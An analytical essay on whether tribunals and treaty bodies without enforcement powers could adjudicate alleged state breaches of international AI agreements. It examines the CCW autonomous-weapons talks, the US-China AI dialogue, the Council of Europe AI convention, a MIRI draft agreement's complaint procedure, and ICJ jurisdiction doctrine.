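# Adjudicating alleged breaches of international AI agreements without enforcement powers

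## What adjudication without enforcement means, and which AI agreements exist

International adjudication means deciding, by a set procedure and on evidence, whether a state has broken an obligation. Courts, arbitral panels and some treaty committees do this. Hardly any of them have enforcement power, meaning the ability to penalize a state that ignores their decision. They depend on the losing state to comply, or on other states to penalize it if it doesn't.

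It is an open question whether a body without enforcement powers could be useful for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), especially those on military AI and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Suppose two states promise each other never to let a machine launch an attack without a human decision. After a clash at sea, one accuses the other of breaking the promise, and the accused state replies that an officer gave the order. A panel hears both sides and publishes a decision, but it cannot make either state obey. There is no public record of a court or treaty body hearing a claim of this kind about AI, so the evidence has to come from treaty texts, legal doctrine, formal models, experiments, the record of courts in other disputes, and the history of arms control.

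### Binding, enforceable, followed

A ruling is binding when the law obliges the parties to carry it out. It is enforceable when someone has the power to penalize a party that refuses. Whether states comply is a question of fact that can be answered only by observing what they do. People who complain that a ruling "has no teeth" usually confuse these three things.

States comply with commitments that are neither legally binding nor enforceable more often than one might expect. Under the Vienna Document, a political commitment, European and North American states exchanged information about their armed forces for years, though no court could have ordered them to. This lasted until Russia found the commitment inconvenient and announced in 2023 that it would stop; an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a US defence-policy outlet, recalls the announcement.

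The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, is the standard example of a body whose decisions bind without dependable enforcement. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the court's decision in any case to which it is a party. The judgment is final, allows no appeal, and binds only the parties and only for that case. Unlike a domestic court, the ICJ has no bailiffs. If the loser does not comply, the same article allows the winner to go to the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member organ for peace and security, which may recommend or decide on measures if it thinks them necessary.

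That "may" leaves the Council free not to act, and any of its five permanent members can block action by voting against it. The Charter requires a state to abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but the article on ICJ judgments is in a different chapter. In 1986 the United States lost an ICJ case that Nicaragua had brought against it, then vetoed a draft Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

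The permanent members of the UN Security Council are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and the United States are the leading AI powers, and Russia is among the states developing AI weapons. Each permanent member can veto enforcement against itself or an ally, so the states whose breaches would worry the others most can block it. The Council can still impose sanctions on a small state with no protector among its members, so a ruling can be enforced against some losing states but not others.

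Some decisions leave nothing to enforce. A declaratory ruling states what the law is, or that a state broke it, and orders nothing, though it can still bind the parties. In the example of the clash at sea, a tribunal might declare that the attack broke the agreement without ordering anyone to pay, withdraw or dismantle anything.

### Who decides, and what they can issue

A tribunal is a court or an arbitral panel whose decisions bind the parties in law. Its members sit as individuals, take no instructions from governments, and ordinarily issue a judgment, called an award in arbitration. The ICJ can also give an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question from an authorised international body such as the UN General Assembly. A single state cannot request one. An advisory case has no defendant, though it may be clear whose conduct prompted the question.

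Many treaties rely instead on a review body, which is a council, committee or commission that the treaty sets up to examine compliance. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees inspections of civil nuclear material, does this alongside its other duties. The most serious step such a body can usually take is to issue a finding of non-compliance, a formal conclusion that a state has not met its treaty obligations. Unlike a court judgment, a finding is not usually binding. Some review bodies consist of independent experts. Others, including the IAEA's board, consist of government representatives who vote as their governments instruct, so review bodies are not clearly distinct from political organs.

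Political organs include the Security Council, the General Assembly and the meetings of a treaty's parties. They can take up a complaint and condemn a state, but they may also decline to consider it, and they have no obligation to hear evidence, give reasons or treat like cases alike. The Security Council has far more enforcement power than any court but much less of a duty to decide on the facts. Under some treaties, a review body makes the finding and refers it to the Council. The evidence then gets a proper hearing, but a permanent member can still veto action by the Council.

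### Autonomous weapons: the Geneva outcome of November 2026

As of December 2026, these bodies have very little to adjudicate. One general AI treaty exists, a convention on AI, human rights and democracy that the Council of Europe drew up. For frontier AI, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a model agreement against premature superintelligence in November 2025, but it remains a proposal. On weapons, the most advanced talks ended in Geneva on 21 November without creating any obligations.

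Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained. An expert group had met formally for thirty days over three years to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (roughly, weapons that can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike). On 4 September the group adopted a report by consensus. Its chair said the agreed elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on risk reduction, responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.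 His summary mentioned no body that would hear one state's complaint against another.

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with this. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next, though Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, the sign for disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to define. Later drafts weakened this to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. Around two in the morning on Saturday the draft still contained the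 word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three both had gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

In December 2021, the parties had already told their experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate asked them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Over five years, the experts' task has moved from measures to elements of an instrument to an instrument, which is some progress, but the instrument's legal status is still unsettled. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reported that the expert group may recommend what the legal nature should be, including a binding protocol, and quoted the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that this path was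 "still open". *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument at all. The two accounts of the wording are hard to reconcile, but both leave the question of legal force undecided.

Adjudication depends almost entirely on whether the parties choose a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines. A binding protocol would give a tribunal rules to apply, provided the parties also gave the tribunal authority to hear the case. A state cannot legally breach voluntary guidelines, though a review body could still compare the state's conduct with the text and publish its findings. France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, according to Stanciuc. In any case brought under such a document, the parties would first dispute whether the provision the claimant relied on was binding.

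The consensus rule also applies to any clause on complaints. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States had opened the week by proposing five years of talks on optional guidelines. Washington and Moscow resisted the word "negotiate", and it is hard to imagine either accepting a body with authority to judge them. According to Anews, Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states implement the existing convention, even though that task involves no judging of claims.

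Løvold concludes that states serious about rules should pursue them elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, pointed to wide support for negotiations, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee in October. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so one made without Russia and the United States could give a tribunal wide powers over the governments least likely to be accused of breaking it.

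The general law of war still covers autonomous weapons, so a state whose drone kills civilians can already face a claim under it. Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law applies in full to weapons using AI, but that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. Letting each state choose would badly hurt a claimant, because a tribunal would have no common standard of control to measure the accused state against.

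### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The two leading AI powers have even less agreed text between them. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. (The White House version uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese version uses "AI".) War on the Rocks notes that neither arrangement has a verification or enforcement mechanism, and classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps by which rivals try to avoid misreading each other. That seems right, and it means that either side has few commitments to breach.

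The most natural complaint is that one side had an incident and kept quiet about it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text would define an incident (such as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash) and who would be at each end of the line. Without a definition, it is unclear whether a government that stayed silent has failed to meet an obligation. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it unclear how, if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A channel lets Washington tell Beijing that it was an accident, but nobody has the job of finding out whether that is true.

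The two presidents met again on 18 and 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

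This is the closest thing the two powers have to the promise in the example of the clash at sea, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains it. An unwritten promise can still be legally binding. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to a spoken assurance that its foreign minister had given about Greenland, but the minister had minuted his own words, so the judges knew what he had said. For Shenzhen, the public has only one side's account, from a television interview, and its scope varies. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" that an AI system makes, and then of "major military actions" and of no "major military operation" starting without a human being involved. A government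 accused of letting a machine fire a single missile could argue that one missile is not a major operation, and a tribunal would have no agreed text to contradict it.

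## What existing and proposed AI agreements say about disputes

After Shenzhen, a written text would settle a dispute only if it also named someone to apply it. Treaties do this in a dispute clause, which sets out how the parties resolve disagreements and whether a court may hear them. The one general AI treaty that governments have signed has a weak dispute clause. The stronger clauses are in researchers' drafts, which did not need any government's agreement.

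### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty deals with disputes in a single sentence, Article 29 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties that disagree about the treaty's interpretation or application must seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the Conference of the Parties. The article sets no deadline and gives neither side a right to take the other to court.

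The Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined the treaty, is meant to help the two sides in a dispute reach a friendly settlement. It may also recommend how to interpret the treaty. A majority of the parties can demand a session. But the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so one government could block any rule that let the others vote on its conduct.

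The parties do most of the checking themselves. Each must set up or designate independent bodies to oversee its compliance, and must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The explanatory report, also by the Council of Europe (2024), partly explains why the drafters didn't create more mechanisms, noting that the parties' existing human rights obligations already give them ways to adjudicate conflicts. For Council of Europe members, these include the European Court of Human Rights, where one state can bring a case against another. That court has no jurisdiction over Canada and Japan, which have also signed the AI convention.

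A claimant would also struggle to show a breach. The convention mostly obliges parties to "adopt or maintain" measures suited to the level of risk. According to the explanatory report, each party can choose the measures it thinks appropriate, including administrative or non-binding ones, and even circulars. A government accused of doing too little could therefore cite a circular as evidence of compliance.

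For military and frontier AI, the exclusions in Article 3 matter more than the dispute clause. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities are still supposed to respect international law. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So it would not cover the clash at sea, and it would probably not cover a company privately training a frontier model.

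Albania signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU had ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification, so the convention had evidently not reached five ratifications by mid-June. None of the other ten signatories from Albania to Liechtenstein in the database's alphabetical list had ratified. There is a three-month waiting period after the fifth ratification, which therefore had to arrive by the end of August for the convention to be in force on 1 December.

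The United States took part in the negotiations as an observer. China did not take part and can now join only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

As far as the chair's summary shows, the September text from the autonomous weapons talks has no complaints procedure. If a protocol follows, the parties have a precedent in the CCW's landmines protocol, as amended in 1996. Under that protocol, states promise to consult each other about problems of interpretation and application, directly or through the UN Secretary-General, but nobody decides who was right.

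### A complaint under the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think such AI could cause human extinction.

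The draft's main rule would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model), and runs above 10^22 would need approval. According to the draft, it would be better to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training, and a numerical cap also prevents disputes about what words mean. Under another provision, any unauthorised run over the limit would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the accused state intended, so the accuser would not have to argue about motive.

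The rules on research are much vaguer. Parties must not allow certain work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. A division of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, interprets this restriction and can also change it. Every party has a representative in the division, so a state that accuses another of banned research would also help define what is banned.

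Complaints follow Article XI. A party that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the accuser may ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council shares any relevant information it has, and may tell the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site where it suspects a breach.

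If the Council finds a violation, it may:

- reprimand the state;
- require extra monitoring or restrictions on its AI activities;
- require it to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that parties take "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

The Council has no troops or customs officers, so most of these measures depend on the accused state complying or on other states acting. A possible exception is in the article on chip monitoring, where the verification methods may include a remote switch that lets the Council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance. This would give the Council real enforcement power if someone builds a switch that a determined government cannot bypass. The drafters cite a 2024 estimate that ideal versions of such security mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant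 progress since then.

Article XI sets no standard of proof and does not require the Council to give reasons or publish its decision. This is a serious gap because the procedure relies on other states to act on the outcome, and a government asked to impose sanctions would want to know what the Council found and on what evidence.

### Who sits on the Council

Under Article III, the Council has two members at first, the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions require consensus. No rule makes an accused member stand aside, so either country can block a finding against itself. Any other accused state has no vote and avoids a finding only if one of the two members blocks it.

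A finding made in response to a complaint would need the agreement of both council members even if it didn't count as "proactive" and so fell outside the consensus rule. The draft has no other voting rule for findings, and a majority of a two-member council is both members. Article X separately requires consensus for challenge inspections, so the question doesn't arise for them.

If Japan accused China of hiding a data centre, China could block both the inspection and the finding. Japan could join the debate only if China and the United States agreed to invite it, and it would have no vote. If China accused Japan, the inspection could go ahead if the United States agreed, and Japan would have to open the site within 24 hours. Japan would still have some leverage, because both the inspected state and the accuser must approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved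 inspectors ready, which should limit stalling.

The drafters chose this arrangement because, they argue, no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and strong states will join only if it suits their national security and economic interests. They also think that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect both powers to run their own verification programmes rather than rely on the Council for the facts, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it learned, unfiltered. The two Council members would therefore investigate suspected breaches as well as judge them, even in a dispute between themselves.

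In a dispute between the United States and China, Article XI provides only a timetable for consultation, because nobody can decide the case if they disagree. The two countries adjudicate everyone else's disputes. That may be the most they would accept, but it means no one can rule on a dispute between them, which is the most likely serious one.

### What the drafters changed in the chemical weapons model

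Scher and colleagues based Article XI on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and has more than 190 parties. They kept its sequence of clarification, inspection and remedies but not its voting rules.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request for clarification | 10 days | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify |
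| Executive Council | 41 members, two-thirds majority on matters of substance | United States and China at first, by consensus |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it | Goes ahead only if every Council member agrees |
| Accused state's vote on the inspection | None | A veto, if it sits on the Council |
| Role for a court | International Court of Justice, if both sides consent | None in the articles |

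The MIRI draft's biggest change from the chemical weapons treaty is its rule on inspections. Under the treaty, the Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. An inspection therefore goes ahead if the members can't agree, whereas under the MIRI draft it does not. The draft also compares its Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members and decides most questions by majority, so no single state can block a finding.

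The MIRI draft and the Chemical Weapons Convention also differ in who decides on remedies. According to the drafters' commentary, the chemical weapons Council can recommend remedies, including sanctions. But Article XII of the convention gives most of that power to the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote. The Conference can suspend a state's rights, as it did with Syria's in 2021, and can recommend collective measures. In especially grave cases, it must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The MIRI draft has no such assembly. All parties would meet at a review conference every three years, but its Council would keep the power to find violations and recommend remedies.

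Article XIV of the older treaty also lets two states in a dispute go to the International Court of Justice together, and lets the treaty's organs ask the court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises it. The drafters mention the court in their commentary but give it no role in their article. They don't argue against courts as such, but AI moves so fast that they want rulings in hours or days, so that a frightened state might wait for one before it attacks. The International Court of Justice usually takes years to decide a case.

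### A run that takes a week

Even this timetable is tight by the draft's own figures. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, so 1,600 would need about 7.3 days. At the drafters' 2025 prices, 1,600 chips cost around $50 million, which is little for a government. The drafters think that intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but say it is unclear whether they can find clusters of 1,000.

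Suppose a state starts such a run in secret and a rival learns of it within the hour. The run passes 10^22 operations, the threshold for approval, in under two hours. The rival sends its notice at once. The accused state takes all five days to reply and says that the building houses a weather model. If the Council then orders an inspection immediately, the state has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Six days have now passed, not counting the Council's deliberations, and about 31 hours of training remain. If the rival had noticed two days into the run, the model would have been finished before the inspectors arrived.

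This assumes the five days start with the notice. If they start with the acknowledgement, the process takes seven and a half days, and the run ends about five hours before the inspectors get in.

However, Article X lets a party request a challenge inspection without asking for clarification first. If the Council agreed on the first day, inspectors could enter the site on the second, with more than five days of training left. In this example, a veto could do more damage than the deadlines, because a Council that wants to act can catch the run in time, but China or the United States can veto an inspection of its own site.

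If a finding came late, the model would already be finished, and the state could copy and move it. The draft's remedies include giving up hardware but do not mention the model, although the list isn't exhaustive and "restrictions on AI activities" might cover it. A model at the 10^24 limit is not especially alarming, since between 50 and 100 models had passed that mark by mid-2025, by the drafters' count. A run a hundred times larger on the same 1,600 chips would take about two years, which leaves plenty of time for a hearing. The risk of a late ruling is greatest when a state has a large cluster that nobody has found, or when better methods let it do more with less computing. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, which is one reason their agreement bans research as well as large runs.

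The figures rest on assumptions that favor a cheater. They assume that the chips work at half their theoretical maximum, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, and that linking a hundred times as many chips causes no loss of efficiency. A less efficient run would take longer.

### Acting before the Council rules

Article XII allows a party to take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. The party does not need the Council's permission. Force is supposed to be a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, but the draft waives that order in emergencies. The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. Other parties agree not to retaliate against a measured action.

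The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that a strike was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can apply the same measures as for any other violation. A party can also complain under Article XI that another has misused Protective Actions. But the same voting rule applies, so if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country on bad evidence, it could block the finding against itself.

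The agreement also probably could not make such a strike lawful. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they read as covering pre-emptive action. Many states reject that reading, and the Charter states that it prevails over other treaties. A country that never joined the agreement would not have accepted the arrangement.

Still, the draft gives rulings a clear purpose. Article I commits the parties to dispute resolution "to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". The procedure is measured in days, in the hope that states will wait for it to finish, though the draft acknowledges that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Even an unenforceable ruling would be useful if it persuaded a nervous government that a suspicious building was in fact housing a weather model. But the government is unlikely to believe the ruling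 if the accused state could have vetoed any other outcome.

### Drafts that leave the deciding to others

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a ban at the same figure, 10^24 FLOP, with almost no institutions to support it. Under Article XII of this draft, states in a dispute consult each other and settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which could include a court or an arbitral panel if both sides agreed. An international agency would verify compliance, but the parties would negotiate its creation only after joining. Until the agency existed, a state that suspected someone of building highly dangerous AI would report it to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

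Miotti offers the text as a template and gives no specific reason for leaving out a tribunal. The clause appears to be borrowed, as it matches almost word for word the first paragraph of the dispute article in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The AI draft omits that article's second paragraph, which allows the meeting of the parties to offer its help and recommend a time limit. The draft clause is very close to what the Council of Europe's members negotiated a year later, but slightly weaker, because they kept a role for their Conference.

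Other proposals emphasize penalties over hearings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear non-proliferation regime as its model and proposes a global oversight body for chip production, exports and ownership. Violators could lose their licences for offline computing or face trade restrictions, and chips could shut themselves down on reaching a FLOP cap. An automatic shutdown would need no ruling unless the chip's owner disputed the count. Trade restrictions would need one because they would apply to actors "found violating" the limits, and the oversight body would presumably make that finding.

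The same proposal draws a mixed lesson from North Korea's announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which not all other states have recognised. An accused state can try to end a dispute by leaving the agreement. The Council of Europe convention requires slightly more than three months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and the surrender or disabling of every sizeable chip cluster, though a state willing to meet those conditions would have little reason to leave. The departing state would also remain exposed to Protective Actions.

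*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead recommends drawing lessons from the dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to design a transparent, impartial and enforceable mechanism. WTO panels have decided hundreds of cases, including some between the United States and China. But the system works partly because a member that wins can get permission to raise tariffs on a loser that doesn't comply. In a dispute over frontier AI, the nearest equivalent might be to withhold chips, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so it has less left to threaten. The trade system has also proved easy for a large member to disable. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which became unable to hear cases in December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the dispute unresolved by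 appealing.

### How far drafts count as evidence

These proposals show what their designers think a dispute procedure needs, but not that a government would consent to it. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and that precedents show only that a provision is feasible, not that it will work. Even feasibility is in doubt where a draft departs from its precedent, as theirs departs from the chemical weapons treaty on who can block a decision.

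The signed convention is better, though limited, evidence of what states will consent to. The states that negotiated it were mostly allies and had already excluded defence from its scope, yet they agreed only to settle disputes by negotiation and other friendly means. They might still accept something stronger in an arms agreement, where each side has more to fear from cheating. More than 190 states have accepted chemical weapons inspections that an accused government cannot veto. But most of them had no chemical weapons to give up, while the leading AI powers would be giving up a technology on which they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

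Scher and colleagues expect governments to move in six stages, and their plan provides no one to hear complaints until the fourth, when the full agreement arrives. The plan begins with joint declarations, voluntary transparency and secure channels between officials, which is roughly where Washington and Beijing stood at the end of 2026. Notification of large training runs comes next, followed by negotiated limits and trials of verification.

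## Whether a court could hear the case at all

Until one of those later stages produces a treaty, a state with a complaint about AI can only take it to existing courts. Most complaints would fail before any judge looked at the evidence, because an international court first has to decide whether it has jurisdiction, meaning the legal power to hear the case, and the accused state can usually find several reasons why it doesn't.

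### Consent

No state has to answer to an international court unless it has agreed to. A state can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction through a special agreement with its opponent about one dispute, the dispute clause of a treaty, or a general declaration. A state that makes a declaration accepts jurisdiction in advance over any claim from another state that has also made one. According to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief*, Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number of states with declarations to 75.

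The United States, China and Russia have no declarations in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States ended its declaration in 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it. In 1972 China repudiated an earlier Chinese government's acceptance, and Russia has never made a declaration. When the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states in April 2014, it could only invite these three, along with France, Israel and North Korea, to accept the court's jurisdiction for that one case, and none did. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration.

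Declarations also come with reservations. India excludes disputes with members of the Commonwealth and disputes connected with armed conflict. In 1999 an Indian fighter shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft, and when Pakistan sued, the court dismissed the case because of the Commonwealth reservation. That reservation would also have barred the case if the fighter had been an autonomous drone. A respondent can also rely on a reservation in the claimant's own declaration, as Norway did against France in 1957.

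Some governments have gone further and required advance notice of claims. Canada narrowed its declaration in August 2023 and now requires six months' written notice before anyone sues it. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the change an effective withdrawal. Canada has also reserved the right to change its reservations with immediate effect (text reproduced in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database). A state that notified Canada of an AI claim would therefore give it six months to exclude the claim. The British declaration has the same two features.

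Treaty clauses give the court jurisdiction over some states that have made no general declaration accepting it. In 1989 the Soviet Union withdrew its reservations to these clauses in six human rights treaties, including the conventions on genocide and racial discrimination, which later allowed Georgia and Ukraine to sue Russia. The United States and China have kept their reservations to the clauses in those two conventions.

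The wording of a clause can also defeat a claim. Under the racial discrimination convention, the court can hear only disputes that the parties have not settled by negotiation or by the convention's own procedures. In 2011 the court dismissed Georgia's case because Georgia had not first tried to negotiate with Russia about racial discrimination. Drafters who want quick rulings on AI should put a deadline of days or weeks on any such condition, or leave it out.

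### A dispute that the other side knows about

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, could proceed only against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. Its case against Britain rested on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. It argued that Britain had avoided such talks and was modernising its arsenal instead. It asked the court to declare a breach and order Britain to comply within a year. A country with no frontier AI might bring a similar claim against the AI powers if they promised to negotiate limits and then did not.

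In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice did not rule on Article VI. The judgment addresses only the first of Britain's five objections, that the two states had no dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its case. The majority held that a dispute exists only if the respondent was aware, or "could not have been unaware", that the claimant positively opposed its views.

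The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two statements:

- In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament. The court read this as encouragement, which accused nobody of a breach.
- In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, it said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. This was an accusation, but it named no country and no particular conduct, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and Britain was not there.

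The claimant also could not rely on the two states' opposite votes on a disarmament resolution in the General Assembly, because such a resolution contains many propositions and a vote does not show what a government thinks of each. Filing the case could not create the dispute either, because Britain would then have had no chance to respond to the accusation before it was sued.

In the British case, the judges split eight to eight, and President Abraham's casting vote decided it for Britain. *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a note by the London law firm Fietta, records that the votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven. All six judges from nuclear-armed states (Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States) voted to dismiss the British case. This is weak evidence of bias, because judges sit as individuals and an Italian and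 a Japanese judge voted the same way, but a small state thinking of suing an AI power would notice the pattern.

Crawford, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford*, objected that neither the court nor its predecessor had ever rejected a whole case on this ground. He argued that earlier judgments had sometimes noted that a respondent was aware of a dispute, but had never required it. The court had also been willing to overlook a defect that the claimant could cure by filing again. In his view, the dispute over disarmament was multilateral, and the Marshall Islands had taken a side in it. Britain publicly acknowledged its nuclear weapons, so a complaint about states that possess them did not need to name it. India and Pakistan had attended the Nayarit conference, he noted, yet the court still found that neither was aware of a dispute. Yusuf, in *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*,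 also thought that the awareness test broke with the court's earlier decisions.

Crawford's argument about refiling is persuasive, because a single letter to London would have cured the defect. But Britain soon removed that option by changing its declaration in February 2017 to exclude claims about nuclear disarmament unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the NPT also consented and took part in the case.

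A state alleging a breach of an AI agreement can establish that a dispute exists by sending the accused government a diplomatic note. The note has to identify the conduct and every obligation the state means to rely on. When Belgium sued Senegal over a former dictator, Crawford recalls, the court refused to hear the part of the claim based on customary law (unwritten rules that bind states generally), because Belgium's notes had mentioned only the treaty against torture. In October 2019, The Gambia sent Myanmar a note about the persecution of the Rohingya minority, and it sued a month later. The court inferred a dispute from Myanmar's silence. A speech in Geneva about "some states" that resist rules on autonomous weapons would not be enough. If the breach is a secret training run, though, a precise note might reveal how the claimant found out.

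### Who may sue

If a country trains a model above an agreed limit and nobody is harmed, it isn't obvious who has the right to complain. In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, because it found that they had no legal interest of their own in the matter. The judges were evenly split, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

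The court has since accepted that some treaties create obligations *erga omnes partes*, which each party owes to all the others, so any of them may sue over a breach. It first allowed a claim on this basis in Belgium's case against Senegal, where Hissène Habré had taken refuge after ruling Chad from 1982 to 1990. Belgium had spent years asking Senegal to extradite him or put him on trial, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012). The full judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), let Belgium sue because it was a party to the Convention against Torture, without having to show that Senegal's inaction had injured it.

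The Gambia had even less connection with the events in Myanmar. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) describes its case as the first brought under the Genocide Convention by a state with no direct link to the alleged crimes. Myanmar argued that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. Mondaq's *The Gambia v Myanmar ICJ Pronounces on Key Issues in International Law* explains that Bangladesh could not sue because of its own reservation to the convention's court clause. Myanmar said that this should stop The Gambia as well. In 2022 the court rejected the argument by fifteen votes to one, reasoning that the parties to the convention have no individual interests to protect, only a common interest in preventing genocide. Judge Xue of China dissented because she did not accept that a common interest gave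 every party a right to sue.

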